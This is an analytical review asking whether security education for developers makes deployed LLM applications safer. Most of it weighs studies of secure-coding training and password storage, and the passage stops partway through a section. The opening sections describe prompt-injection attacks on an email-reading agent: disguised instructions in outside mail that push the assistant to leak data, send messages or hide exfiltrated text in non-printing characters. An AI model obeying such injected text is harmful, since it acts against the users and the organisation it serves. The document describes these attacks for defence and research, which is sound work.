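# Does developer education reduce vulnerabilities in deployed LLM applications?

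## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. An LLM application is software that sends input to such a model and uses its output. For example, a company might build an email assistant for its staff. When an employee asks it to answer a customer's question, the software searches the mailbox, passes the relevant messages to the model, and sends the reply the model writes. Model suppliers and security standards bodies publish a lot of advice for developers of such applications. Whether teaching those developers about security makes the finished applications harder to attack is a separate question, and what would count as an answer needs careful definition.

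### An assistant that reads email

The assistant is an agent because it can send the reply itself. An agent is an LLM application whose model chooses and carries out actions through tools, which are ordinary functions the model can call, such as "search the mailbox" or "send an email". The model itself only produces text. When that text is a call to the sending tool, with a recipient and a body filled in, the surrounding software runs the function and the email leaves the company.

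But anyone can write to the company and so put text in front of the model. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it act against the builder's or user's intentions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar assistant. The employee who uses it has nothing to gain by attacking it, since it can do only what she can already do herself. An outsider might want it to leak plans for an unannounced project, ask a colleague in her name to ignore an alert, or delete a message before she reads it.

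An outside attacker has to succeed at several steps. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated an email assistant with a `send_email` tool and invited people to attack it. In the harder versions, the attacker's email first has to come up when the assistant searches the mailbox. It then has to get past the defence in place and make the model call the tool with the recipient and content the attacker wants. The danger also exists outside simulations. Microsoft has issued an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, for an injection that arrived by email.

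A prompt injection attack can read like routine office email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one from 2025 that follows up on restructuring materials, lists a few action items, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". Nobody has a complete fix, because a model receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says this is not the kind of problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

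A builder is a person or team that makes an LLM application on a model or platform that others supply. The term includes people who are not programmers. For example, Microsoft (2026) describes a member of a support team who makes a help desk agent in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents with little or no code. The maker connects the agent to an internal database and decides that it needs no login, since only colleagues will use it. No alert goes off and nobody reviews the decision. A course for software engineers would probably never reach this builder.

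### Five ways to influence a builder

The email assistant's builder has to make decisions such as whether a person must approve each reply before it goes out and whose access rights the assistant uses. Other people can try to influence those decisions in five ways.

Developer education means courses, workshops and exercises intended to change what developers know and do about security. For LLM applications, it might be an afternoon in which the developer attacks a practice assistant by email, watches it give away a file, and then adds an approval step. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls awareness among developers "a key first step" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He observes that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection.

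Guidance is written advice that a builder may follow or ignore, such as documentation, checklists and risk lists. In its developer documentation, OpenAI advises builders to always require approval for sensitive actions. David C relays the rule that a model that processes email from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools, and this rule applies directly to the email assistant. Reading such rules involves no practice, and nobody checks that builders have read them.

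A reminder prompts developers to think about security while they work, without teaching them anything new. Copilot Studio scans an agent before publication and, according to Microsoft, shows a warning if the builder has changed certain secure settings. One of these settings concerns credentials. If the email assistant ran on the builder's own credentials, everyone who used it would do so with the builder's access to mail. The builder is warned of that risk but can still publish the agent.

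A safe default is a protection that is on unless someone turns it off. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. When a builder connects a model this way, OpenAI holds each tool call until the builder's application approves it, unless the builder sets `require_approval` to "never". The sample code in OpenAI's documentation uses "never", which is reasonable because it connects to a public server that contains only documentation, and OpenAI tells readers to use approvals when they share sensitive data. But a builder who copies the sample and swaps in a mail server will also copy that setting.

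An enforced protection is one that the builder cannot turn off, or can turn off only with approval. For example, a Copilot Studio administrator can block the email-sending action in the agents that an organisation's staff build. A supplier can get a similar result by leaving out a capability. Google's list of what agents can do through its Gmail MCP server covers searching and reading mail, listing and applying labels, and creating drafts, but not sending mail. If that server were the assistant's only connection to the mailbox, the assistant could prepare replies, but a person would have to send them.

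The wording of a rule does not reliably show whether it is guidance or a safe default. Google says builders who connect agents to Gmail and other Workspace data "must screen" prompts and responses for injection attacks, but its screening service is off until the builder enables it, and a builder may use another solution and document it instead. This rule is therefore guidance backed by a policy. With a safe default, screening would already be on when the builder started. Defaults can also be unsafe. Microsoft notes that certain tools use the builder's own credentials by default, which is one reason some agents end up running on them.

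Each of the five tries, in large part, to limit the damage an attacker can do after fooling the model. OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to that worker, so the company's software caps the amount. The two limits that matter most for the email assistant are least privilege and sandboxing. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs, so an assistant that only sorts mail gets no permission to send any. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. If the assistant runs code to analyse an attached spreadsheet, a sandbox can keep that code away from the rest of the mailbox and the internet.

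### What a study can measure

Suppose someone teaches developers about prompt injection and wants to know whether the teaching helped. A study could measure quiz scores, stated intentions, behaviour in a test task, weaknesses in code, vulnerabilities in deployed systems, or incidents, listed here from weakest evidence to strongest.

Quiz scores are the easiest to collect. A high score shows that a developer knew, when tested, that an incoming email can carry instructions to the model, but she may still consider this the model supplier's problem. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask what she intends to do about it, but she may promise an approval step before she knows whether the sales team will accept forty approvals a day.

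In a test task, the researcher gives a developer a half-finished assistant and two hours, and observes whether she adds the approval step. This tells the researcher more than asking her would. But the task differs from her next real project because she knows somebody is watching, no customer is waiting, and if the course ended last week, she can guess what the exercise is about.

That objection doesn't apply to flaws in real projects, but for these the distinction between a weakness and a vulnerability is important. A weakness is a flaw in code that could lead to a security failure, whether or not anyone can exploit it where the code runs. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in the system as deployed. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, makes much the same distinction, defining a weakness as a condition that could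 contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances".

API misuse is a common source of weaknesses. An API is the set of calls through which one piece of software uses another, and misusing it means calling it in a way that runs but breaks the security it was meant to provide. For example, a developer who tires of approval requests might write three lines of code that automatically approve them all. The program works and the approval setting is still on, but no person sees the requests.

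Whether that is also a vulnerability depends on where the assistant runs. If an administrator has blocked it from sending mail, an outsider may gain nothing from the automatic yes. A deployed assistant can also be vulnerable when its code has no weaknesses, for example if somebody gives it far more access to a mailbox than it needs. A count of weaknesses can therefore fall without the deployed product getting any safer.

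The question concerns vulnerabilities in deployed systems, which are hard to count. Someone has to attack the running product, with permission, or wait for others to report what they found. Counting is harder still for LLM applications because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In testing, the restructuring email that OpenAI reproduces worked half the time when the user made one particular request. A tester who tried it once would have an even chance of missing the vulnerability.

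Incidents are attacks that took place and were noticed. They rank highest because they are the harm itself, but they are a noisy measure of what builders have learned, since they depend on who chooses to attack and who keeps good logs. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a well-known list of the top ten risks in LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the August 2026 version ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, although the number of recorded incidents is relatively low. A company with no incidents may have a careful builder, or nobody may have tried to attack it yet. Fewer vulnerabilities also don't guarantee fewer incidents, because if training eliminates four vulnerabilities out of five, a determined attacker can use the fifth.

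Direct evidence would come from a randomized trial. A researcher would train a randomly chosen group of LLM application developers, leave the others untrained, and let both groups ship their products. Some months later, the same testers would attack every product and count the successful attacks. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Most of the existing evidence is lower in the order or concerns ordinary software, so applying it to the company's email assistant requires inference.

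### The claim as five premises

The statement that developer education reduces vulnerabilities in deployed LLM applications combines at least five claims, which are discussed in turn below.

1. **Training improves the code people write when tested.** If builders fresh from a course still leave the approval step out of an exercise, there is little reason to expect better of them at work.
2. **They apply it when nobody mentions security.** The request on the builder's desk will be to answer customers faster, with no word about attackers.
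3. **The available interfaces let them do it correctly.** A builder who has learned least privilege will want read-only access for an assistant that only summarises mail. The older Gmail connector that OpenAI documents has functions for searching and reading messages and none for changing them, yet the permission it lists for those functions is `gmail.modify`.
4. **Their team gives them time and authority.** The builder may know that every outgoing reply needs a human check and have no power to delay the launch, or to overrule the manager who promised full automation.
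5. **The taught practice stops the attack.** Approval by the user is a reasonable thing to teach. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a vigilant user might miss data that an attacker has caused the assistant to hide in a draft as non-printing characters, and that checking a draft through a voice interface is harder than checking it on a screen.

Moderate doubts about each premise combine into a large doubt about the claim. If each of the five premises held in four out of five cases, given that the ones before it held, training would have its full effect in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are illustrative, and the real ones surely vary between premises. The premises can also hold in part, and a practice that stops three out of four attacks is still worth teaching. Education may also work through fewer steps, for instance if a builder who understands what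 the approval setting is for leaves it on.

The remedy depends on which premise fails. A builder who knows the practice but forgets it may need only a reminder. If the interface offers no narrow permission, the supplier has to add one. If a manager has refused to allow time for the practice, a better course for the builder will not help, but training the manager might.

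## Trials and surveys of secure-coding training

The first of the five premises is that developers tested soon after a security course write safer code. It is the easiest to study, since it requires only a course, a programming task and someone to check the results, yet few researchers have studied it. In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) searched the literature and found no earlier work that focused mainly on whether training changes the security of code, so they pieced together an answer from studies that focused on other questions. One study from 2026 tests the premise directly, but with only twelve people. All of this research concerns ordinary software, and there appears to be no study with even twelve builders of LLM applications.

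### Twelve developers before and after training

Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) recruited twelve developers for *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, six with up to five years of professional experience and six with more. Each developer completed one round of programming before a training package and one after. In both rounds, they used Java and Spring Boot, a common web framework, to build features for a user account system, such as registration, login, password resets, administrator roles and document handling.

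The developers wrote the code with help from an LLM. They all used the same version of GPT-5.2 through the same web page, on laptops that the researchers had set up. But the software they produced contained no LLM, so the study provides no evidence about prompt injection.

The researchers wrote two sets of tasks. Half of the developers did set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half did set B first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of training. Everyone began each round from the same nearly empty project. The requirements were written as "The system shall ..." and described functions, and developers had to work out what security those functions needed.

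The training combined ordinary security teaching, a scheme of six layers at which a protection can sit, and a template for writing prompts. The layers run from the Java language up to the application's own rules. For example, a missing check on whether a user may open a particular document is a flaw in the top layer. Before the training, developers prompted the model however they liked. Afterwards, they had to specify what the feature should do, the language and framework versions, how to handle logins, permissions and inputs, and which security assumptions the code should respect.

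Two of the authors then read all 24 programs with a review guide and recorded each weakness and its severity.

| Severity | Before training: total (average per program) | After training: total (average per program) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 (2.0) | 5 (0.4) |
| High | 80 (6.7) | 54 (4.5) |
| Medium | 38 (3.2) | 33 (2.8) |
| Low | 20 (1.7) | 19 (1.6) |
| All | 162 (13.5) | 111 (9.25) |

The total number of weaknesses fell by 31.5% and the number of critical ones by 79%. Kharma and colleagues' main measure was a weighted score that assigns four points to each critical weakness, three to each high, two to each medium and one to each low. It fell from 432 to 267. Nine developers improved on this score, two stayed level and one got worse. If the training had made no difference, a result this lopsided would be unlikely (p = 0.0059).

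The improvement was uneven across developers. Two of them, who went from 17 weaknesses to 2 and from 12 to 2, account for about half of the net fall. The drop in critical weaknesses was more widespread. Ten of the twelve programs had at least one before the training, and four did afterwards. However, eleven of the twelve programs written after the training still had two or more high-severity weaknesses. Nobody tried to exploit the weaknesses, so it isn't clear how many would have been vulnerabilities in a running product.

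Most of the improvement came from two classes of weakness. Flaws in authorization, which determines who may see or change what, fell from 30 to 14, and flaws in login, password rules and account recovery fell from 47 to 26. Three other classes changed little. Flaws in handling sessions and browser requests stayed at 8, flaws involving secrets and cryptography went from 16 to 15, and flaws that leave a system open to overload or repeated guessing rose from 13 to 15.

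Kharma and colleagues suggest that training helped where a developer can state the requirement in a prompt, but did little where security depends on the framework's defaults or on deeper expertise. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it is plausible. If it also holds for agents, a course might help someone building an email assistant specify whose mail it may read, but do less to make them think of limiting how many messages it can send in an hour.

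### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no group that did both rounds without training. By the second round, every developer had already spent a session with the same kind of system, the same starting project and the same model, and might have done better even without training. Swapping the task sets controls for differences in difficulty but not for practice, and developers who start again from a clean project can still remember their earlier code. Kharma and colleagues accept that they cannot fully exclude practice as an explanation, and describe their result as an association rather than proof of cause.

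The prompt template makes it hard to tell how much the teaching contributed. After the training, the template required developers to spell out permissions, input checks and security assumptions for a model that then wrote code from them. Twelve people given the template without any lessons might have improved just as much. This matters to anyone deciding what to pay for, because a company that makes a coding tool could build such a template into it for every user.

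The training also reminded the developers of security shortly before the test, so the second-round results may partly reflect that reminder. The effect may be large. Ryan and colleagues note that developers asked to store passwords in a database have failed to apply what they knew about security until someone asked them to.

The reviewers assessed the programs separately, discussed their disagreements, and used the more severe rating when they could not agree. But they also wrote the study, and they do not describe being blinded to which programs came after the training. They acknowledge that some bias may remain. Bias would most easily affect the severity ratings, because whether a flaw is critical or merely high is often a matter of judgement, and the most striking result is the fall in critical weaknesses. The total count is probably somewhat less vulnerable to bias, although reviewers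 also had to decide what counted as a weakness.

Nobody retested the developers months later, so this design can't show how long any benefit from the course lasted. Ryan and colleagues cite one workplace study in which the momentum from a single training event faded over time.

The package probably had some effect, given how many developers improved and how many critical weaknesses disappeared. But the 31.5% combines the effects of the teaching, template, practice and reminder, and the study cannot separate them.

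*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024) reports an experiment that avoids one of these problems. Junior developers attempted ten short functions without help. They then used one of two vulnerability-finding tools to repair five other pieces of code. Afterwards they attempted the original ten functions again, still without a tool, so any improvement had to come from the developers themselves. They improved more on missing input checks, where the fix is simple and much the same each time, than on flaws such as integer overflow or using memory the program has already released. The researchers concluded that their own tool may teach better than the other one. However, because the developers repeated the same ten functions, practice could explain even more of the improvement than in Kharma and colleagues' study.

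### A contest where other teams attack the code

Both of these experiments measured flaws in code. A programming contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It comes closer to measuring vulnerabilities, because other people attack the programs. Researchers at the University of Maryland ran it several times from 2014. Teams had about two weeks to build a program to a specification, such as a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system, or a cash machine and the bank server it connects to. Other teams then received the source code and looked for ways to break it. To score, they had to submit a test that demonstrated the problem.

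Many of the teams entered the contest as the final project of an online course sequence that included software security and cryptography. Other teams were made up of university students who had not taken it. The two groups can be compared, but the researchers did not assign anyone to take the courses.

The first analysis, *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), covered 101 teams that built working programs. The odds that attackers found a security bug (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they did not) were about 18 times as high for teams from the course as for other teams. This is very weak evidence of the course's effect, because only six of the 101 teams had not taken the course, and all six were in the cash machine contest, where attackers found security bugs in nearly every program. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to about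 470, which is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or serious harm.

Later readers have drawn firmer conclusions from this result than it supports. The 2016 paper says only that the training possibly "played a role", without saying whether it led to more bugs or fewer. Ryan and colleagues cite its p-value of 0.086 to argue that the contest does not rule out a benefit from training, but they do not mention that the estimated effect was an increase in bugs. They are right that a benefit remains possible, but the result gives no particular reason to believe in one.

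A third programming problem brought the number of building teams to 130. In their extended paper of the same name, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) tested which combination of factors best explained the security bugs, and their final model included programming language but not the course. The odds of a security bug were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++ as for those in languages such as Java and Go. In the 2016 paper, the difference between languages was no longer significant once the researchers stopped counting crashes as security bugs. This suggests that much of the difference came from memory errors, which languages like Java largely prevent whether or not the programmer has learned about them.

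For *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months reading 94 of the submissions and identified 182 distinct vulnerabilities. They found no difference between teams with and without the course, and concluded that training and experience probably have a small effect at most. That conclusion seems too strong, because the two groups differed in other ways and some of the students may have taken security classes elsewhere.

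The trained teams' mistakes are more informative, and studying them doesn't require a comparison group. Votipka and colleagues checked the lecture slides and found that the course had discussed every protection the contest problems required. Only 5% of the course teams left out an obvious protection such as encryption, but 55% left out at least one less intuitive one. A common mistake was to encrypt the gallery's log without adding a check that would reveal tampering, so an intruder couldn't read the log but might be able to alter it.

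*Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020), a shorter article by the same researchers, describes many of the competitors as experienced programmers who had just finished 24 weeks of courses. They also had reason to be careful, because they knew that other teams would attack their code. But the scoring rewarded speed and features as well as security, as a real employer might, and the lectures may have covered the less intuitive protections only briefly.

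A long and relevant course did not get most teams to apply everything it taught, even when they expected an attack. It may still have helped with the obvious protections. Prompt injection is probably one of the less intuitive problems, because the attack can look like routine email.

### Security experience among freelancers

Researchers can also look for an effect by giving many developers the same task and checking whether those with a background in security do better. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, although they were mainly interested in Google's Gemini. They hired freelance developers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and included 159 of them in the analysis. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Gemini and a third the paid version.

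The task was a small website in Python, built with the Flask framework, where users register, log in, and add or delete links to their other pages. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. They gave each program up to five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four common flaws. One flaw was SQL injection, in which text that a user types into a form runs as a database command. The analysis included only the 138 working programs.

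Scores were low, averaging 1.95 points out of 5 for developers with previous security experience and 2.20 for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. General programming experience had a significant but weak association with the score, with a correlation of 0.2, so years of experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

The exact size of either association is uncertain because Jost and colleagues report inconsistent figures. They first write that an increase of one standard deviation in programming experience, or roughly five years, multiplied the odds of passing a security check by 1.43, but their results table and another sentence in the same paragraph give 1.23. For security experience, the odds ratio is 0.75 (p = 0.058) in the text and 0.77 (p = 0.151) in the table. Both versions support the same conclusions about statistical significance, but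 the negative association with security experience is much closer to significant in the text than in the table.

The study measured security experience in general, so its result shouldn't be read as a failed trial of training. The researchers counted developers as having security experience if they had taken a course, held a certificate or degree, built security features, worked for a security company, or pursued the subject in their spare time. Of the 96 people who reported some such experience, 45 had taken a course or training. The researchers don't report what those courses taught or how long ago they took place. A 2015 course in network security would have counted, though it might not have covered Flask.

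Security experience was also not randomly assigned. People who seek out security work may differ from others in ways that also affect their code, and the statistical model could adjust for only a few of these differences. The use of Gemini makes the gap harder to interpret, because most of it came from developers with the paid version, who averaged 2.00 with security experience and 2.68 without. Among developers who worked without AI, the averages were almost identical, at 1.81 with experience and 1.80 without. Jost and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may have been overconfident, or that inexperienced ones relied more on Gemini's suggestions, but they could not check because they did not observe how people used the tool.

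The score also had little room to show an advantage. At least 93% of the programs in each group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend, so almost nobody earned the point for preventing it. The study gives employers good reason not to assume that freelancers who list security experience will write safer code, but it can't show whether a good course would help those freelancers.

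Ryan and colleagues describe a laboratory study that reported past security classes and performance as "highly correlated". The figure in its table was −0.313, which would mean that developers who had taken classes did slightly worse. Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether the text or the table was correct.

### How many developers receive training

Training helps only the people who take it. Ryan and colleagues surveyed 962 people who regularly write code, and 381 (39.6%) said they had been offered security or privacy training at work. When asked to describe the training, 220 people (22.9% of the whole sample) mentioned something related to secure coding. Others described privacy training or general advice for office workers, such as how to avoid phishing emails. Another 75 left the answer blank, and if all of them had been offered secure-coding training, the share would be about 31%.

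These figures are approximate, since the researchers recruited people through personal contacts, a conference talk and social media. People who answer a long questionnaire about secure coding may well care more about it than most. The survey also excluded people who do not program, such as support staff who build a help desk agent in Copilot Studio.

The training varied widely. Among the 220 descriptions, 35 suggested continuous training and 31 a yearly or one-off event. At least five people did not or could not attend. Seven people mentioned the same commercial platform, six of them favourably. The seventh called it "mostly a waste of time" because it covered problems her team did not have.

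Training can achieve less when few developers take it. Suppose the whole 31.5% fall in Kharma and colleagues' study came from the training and lasted. If a quarter of developers took the course and wrote a quarter of the code, total weaknesses would fall by only about 8%. An employer can make a course compulsory, but it is harder for a model supplier to do this for builders at thousands of other companies.

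### Satisfaction surveys and vendors' figures

Organisations often judge a course by surveying the people who took it. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) describes a training game for industrial developers and a questionnaire in which participants rated statements such as "I feel that I am prepared to handle secure coding related issues at work". These ratings can help improve the game, but a developer can feel prepared without writing safer code.

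In Jost and colleagues' study, each group of freelancers rated the security of its own programs at between 5.2 and 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, but the programs scored about 2 out of 5.

Gasiba and Lechner (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, asked more than 190 industrial developers whether they knew about secure-coding guidelines and followed them. They argue from the answers that companies need to educate developers. That may well be true, but the answers don't show how much a course would improve developers' knowledge, or whether that improvement would make their products more secure.

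Companies that sell training have an interest in reporting large benefits, and their customer surveys are weak evidence even if every answer is honest. If a vendor reports that its customers had 50% fewer vulnerabilities a year after buying a course, the training may not be the cause. Companies often buy training as part of a wider effort to improve security, and may have hired a security team, bought a scanner and replaced an old framework in the same year. They may also have bought the course after an unusually bad year, in which case the next would probably have been better anyway. Customers who saw no benefit may have cancelled and never received the survey, and the manager who chose the product is sometimes the person who answers it.

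The measurements can also overstate the benefit of training. If the scores come from the vendor's own exercises, developers may only have become better at those exercises. If the customer counts the flaws its scanner reports, the count can fall because developers have learned which patterns the scanner detects. A vendor could deal with much of this by training a randomly chosen half of a customer's teams first and having outsiders test both halves' products before training the rest. It already has the course and the customers, so it is better placed than most academics to run such a trial.

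### What a better trial would need

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, presented in 2025 by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of a different kind of security training. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. They measured whether people fell for the emails during their normal work, instead of asking how confident they felt. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, employees who had recently completed their annual security training were not significantly less likely to be fooled. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the overall reduction from training at 1.7%. One reason may be that people hardly looked at the material. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute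 or less on it, and a third closed the page without engaging. Spotting a fraudulent email is very different from designing software, so these results don't show how well a course for developers would work. But the trial's design is worth copying, because it combined random assignment with repeated measurement of what people did at work.

A useful trial for developers could be much smaller. Researchers could repeat Kharma and colleagues' two rounds with developers randomly assigned to receive the full course, only the prompt template, or neither. Reviewers would not know which group had written each program. A third round some months later would show how much of the benefit lasts. The task could be to build an email assistant, and researchers could run the same set of prompt injection attacks many times against each version.

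The spread of individual results in Kharma and colleagues' study gives a rough estimate of how many developers a trial comparing trained and untrained groups would need. If none of the improvement in that study came from practice, about 20 developers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of it came from practice, each group would need a little over 70. Jost and colleagues, who paid each freelancer $60, had 53 per group.

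## Reminders to developers and to coding models

The second premise, which may be false, is that a developer who writes safer code in a security exercise will also do so when her next task is about something else. Researchers have tested this mainly with one small task, storing users' passwords, because many developers have to do it and experts largely agree on how.

A developer may store passwords badly for at least three reasons. She may not know how to do it properly. She may know, or be able to look it up, but not think of it while getting the feature working. Or she may think of it and decide that it isn't part of the job because nobody asked for it. Courses can teach her how to do it and reminders can prompt her to think of it, but if she thinks security isn't her job, someone has to make it part of the job, for example by writing it into the requirements.

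### How to store a password

If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who copies its database gets all of them. A careful developer therefore stores hashes. A hash function turns a password into a fixed-length string that can't practically be turned back into the password. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

An attacker who steals the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing a long list of common ones and looking for matches, and he can prepare that list before the theft. A salt makes prepared lists useless. It is a random value, different for each user, that the site combines with the password before hashing and stores next to the hash. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, so the attacker has to hash the list again for each user.

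The hash function should also be slow, because an attacker can try many guesses against a fast, general-purpose function such as SHA-256. Functions designed for passwords, such as bcrypt and PBKDF2, repeat the calculation a thousand times or more. With 10,000 repetitions, a user hardly notices the delay at login, but each guess takes the attacker about 10,000 times as long. Newer functions such as Argon2 also use a lot of memory, which makes guessing even harder.

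Developers can get all of this from existing libraries with a few lines of code. Two common mistakes are encrypting the passwords, which anyone who finds the key can reverse, and encoding them in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, which anyone can reverse without a key.

### Forty students and a registration page

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a university social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java programming interfaces, without mentioning security.

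The researchers searched everything the students had written, including code they later deleted. Of the 20 students who received the instruction, 14 attempted secure storage and 12 submitted a program that at least hashed the passwords. Of the 20 who did not receive it, two attempted secure storage and neither submitted it. One of those two had secure storage working, but accidentally deleted part of his code and could not repair it.

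Differences in knowledge can't easily explain this gap, because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random and balanced the groups for programming skill. The students who succeeded didn't need to know much in advance, because the instruction was enough to make them look for a solution. All twelve copied their password code from websites, and nine scored 6 on the researchers' seven-point scale, which corresponds to good industry practice. Half of the students without the instruction were using Spring, a framework with a ready-made password function, but none of them ended up using that function.

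The typical student had taken one security course. Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant link between courses and secure storage, but only twelve programs were secure, so they could have missed a fairly large link. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, drew on interviews with 20 students, most of whom are also among the 40. Some students who understood secure storage well did not use it, while some who knew very little about it wrote secure programs.

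Of the students who had no instruction and wrote insecure programs, eight said they had not known that hashing and salting were important, three said working features mattered more to them, and two said security was not part of the task. Three knew it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Of the other four, two had tried and failed, and two wrongly believed their programs were secure. These answers may not be reliable, since a student who didn't know about hashing might be embarrassed to admit it, and one who did know might find it easier to claim ignorance.

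So the experiment shows that ignorance was often not the main obstacle, but it doesn't separate the other two explanations, because the sentence about secure storage both reminded participants about security and made it part of the job. A reminder alone, such as a warning light in the editor, might have less effect.

Six of the 20 students who received the explicit instruction still never attempted secure storage. All six blamed technical problems, such as trouble connecting to the database. They wanted a working registration page before they turned to security, and some never got that far.

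### Freelancers who thought the job was real

A student in a laboratory has no real users to protect. If the task doesn't mention security, she may reasonably assume the researchers aren't interested in it, whereas a paying client would expect it without asking. Of the 28 students who did not store passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer.

In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that claim by posing as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos. They said they had just lost their developer, and hired freelancers on Freelancer.com to finish the registration page for €100 or €200. Half of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage. Only one of the 43 freelancers suspected a study, and the researchers left him out of their main comparison.

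In that comparison, 13 of the 21 freelancers with the security instruction stored passwords securely in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 without it. The freelancers without the instruction did somewhat better than the students, but most professionals who believed real people would use their code still left the passwords unprotected.

Part of this difference may come from who took the job. At €100, only 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the offer that mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 for the offer that did not. Freelancers who were unsure how to store passwords may have turned the first offer down. At €200, acceptance rates were much closer (14 of 20 and 11 of 14), yet 8 of 12 programs were secure when the offer mentioned security, compared with 3 of 10 when it did not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that selection does not explain the whole effect.

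The freelancers' messages give more support to the third explanation, that security is not part of the job. Ten freelancers said the client should put security in the task description. One thought of security but treated it as the client's decision. He asked whether he should store the passwords securely, then delivered a version that stored them in plain text before the researchers could reply.

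The researchers asked 18 freelancers who had submitted code that stored passwords in plain text whether they could also store them securely. Twelve then hashed the passwords, and the other six used Base64 or encryption. Only four of the twelve reached 6 points. One freelancer called the request "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes to add MD5, an outdated hash function, with no salt. The request got nearly everyone to do something about security, but it also exposed gaps in their knowledge that had not mattered while they were ignoring security.

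The study did not need to deceive freelancers. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated it but told freelancers openly that it was research. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022), the team's own review, reports that this made no significant difference.

Naiakshina's doctoral thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), compared the students and freelancers with 36 developers employed by various companies, who knew they were taking part in research. The company developers submitted significantly more secure programs than the students and chose stronger settings than either other group, but the instruction still had a significant effect on them. Professional experience may make developers' code more secure without making the instruction unnecessary.

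Most of these experiments share a research team, a programming language and a task, so they don't independently confirm a general rule. The size of the task also seems to matter. Naiakshina and colleagues compare their students with 307 GitHub users in another team's experiment, who only had to complete a short function for storing login details. Nobody asked them for security either, yet only 17.4% stored passwords in plain text. They were more experienced than the students, but it may also be easier to remember security when storing the password is the whole task than when the password is one field in a day's work on a registration page. Someone building an email assistant is closer to the students' situation, because choosing whose access rights the assistant uses is one setting among many.

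### Time to plan and a warning to look again

If developers forget about security because they start coding too quickly, it might help to make them plan first. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) tested this with 138 developers recruited online in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*. Every developer had to write code, or a sketch of it, for storing a password. The researchers asked some of them to first write a specification describing, in any form, how the program should store it. The request did not mention security.

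The developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 on the same seven-point scale, and the others averaged 0.47. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are very low. Of the 138 developers, 62% scored zero and only two reached 6 points. Those two were both in the specification group and accounted for almost a fifth of its points. But the comparison may understate the effect of planning, because 43 of the 77 developers who were not asked for a specification said afterwards that they had made a plan anyway.

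These results suggest ignorance more strongly than the student experiment's results do. Of the 53 developers who hashed the password, only 19 also used a salt. Somebody who hashes a password is presumably thinking about security, so the developers who left out the salt probably didn't know to add it. Hallett and colleagues also found that many developers named sensible threats and were confident in their programs, and concluded that the developers' knowledge of good practice was out of date. But the developers received £5 and their code did not have to run, so some may have left out details they would include at work.

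*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) more directly separated forgetting from not knowing, by testing the same people before and after a warning. The 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The code didn't properly check user input, which allowed SQL injection in one version and, in the other, let a user gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

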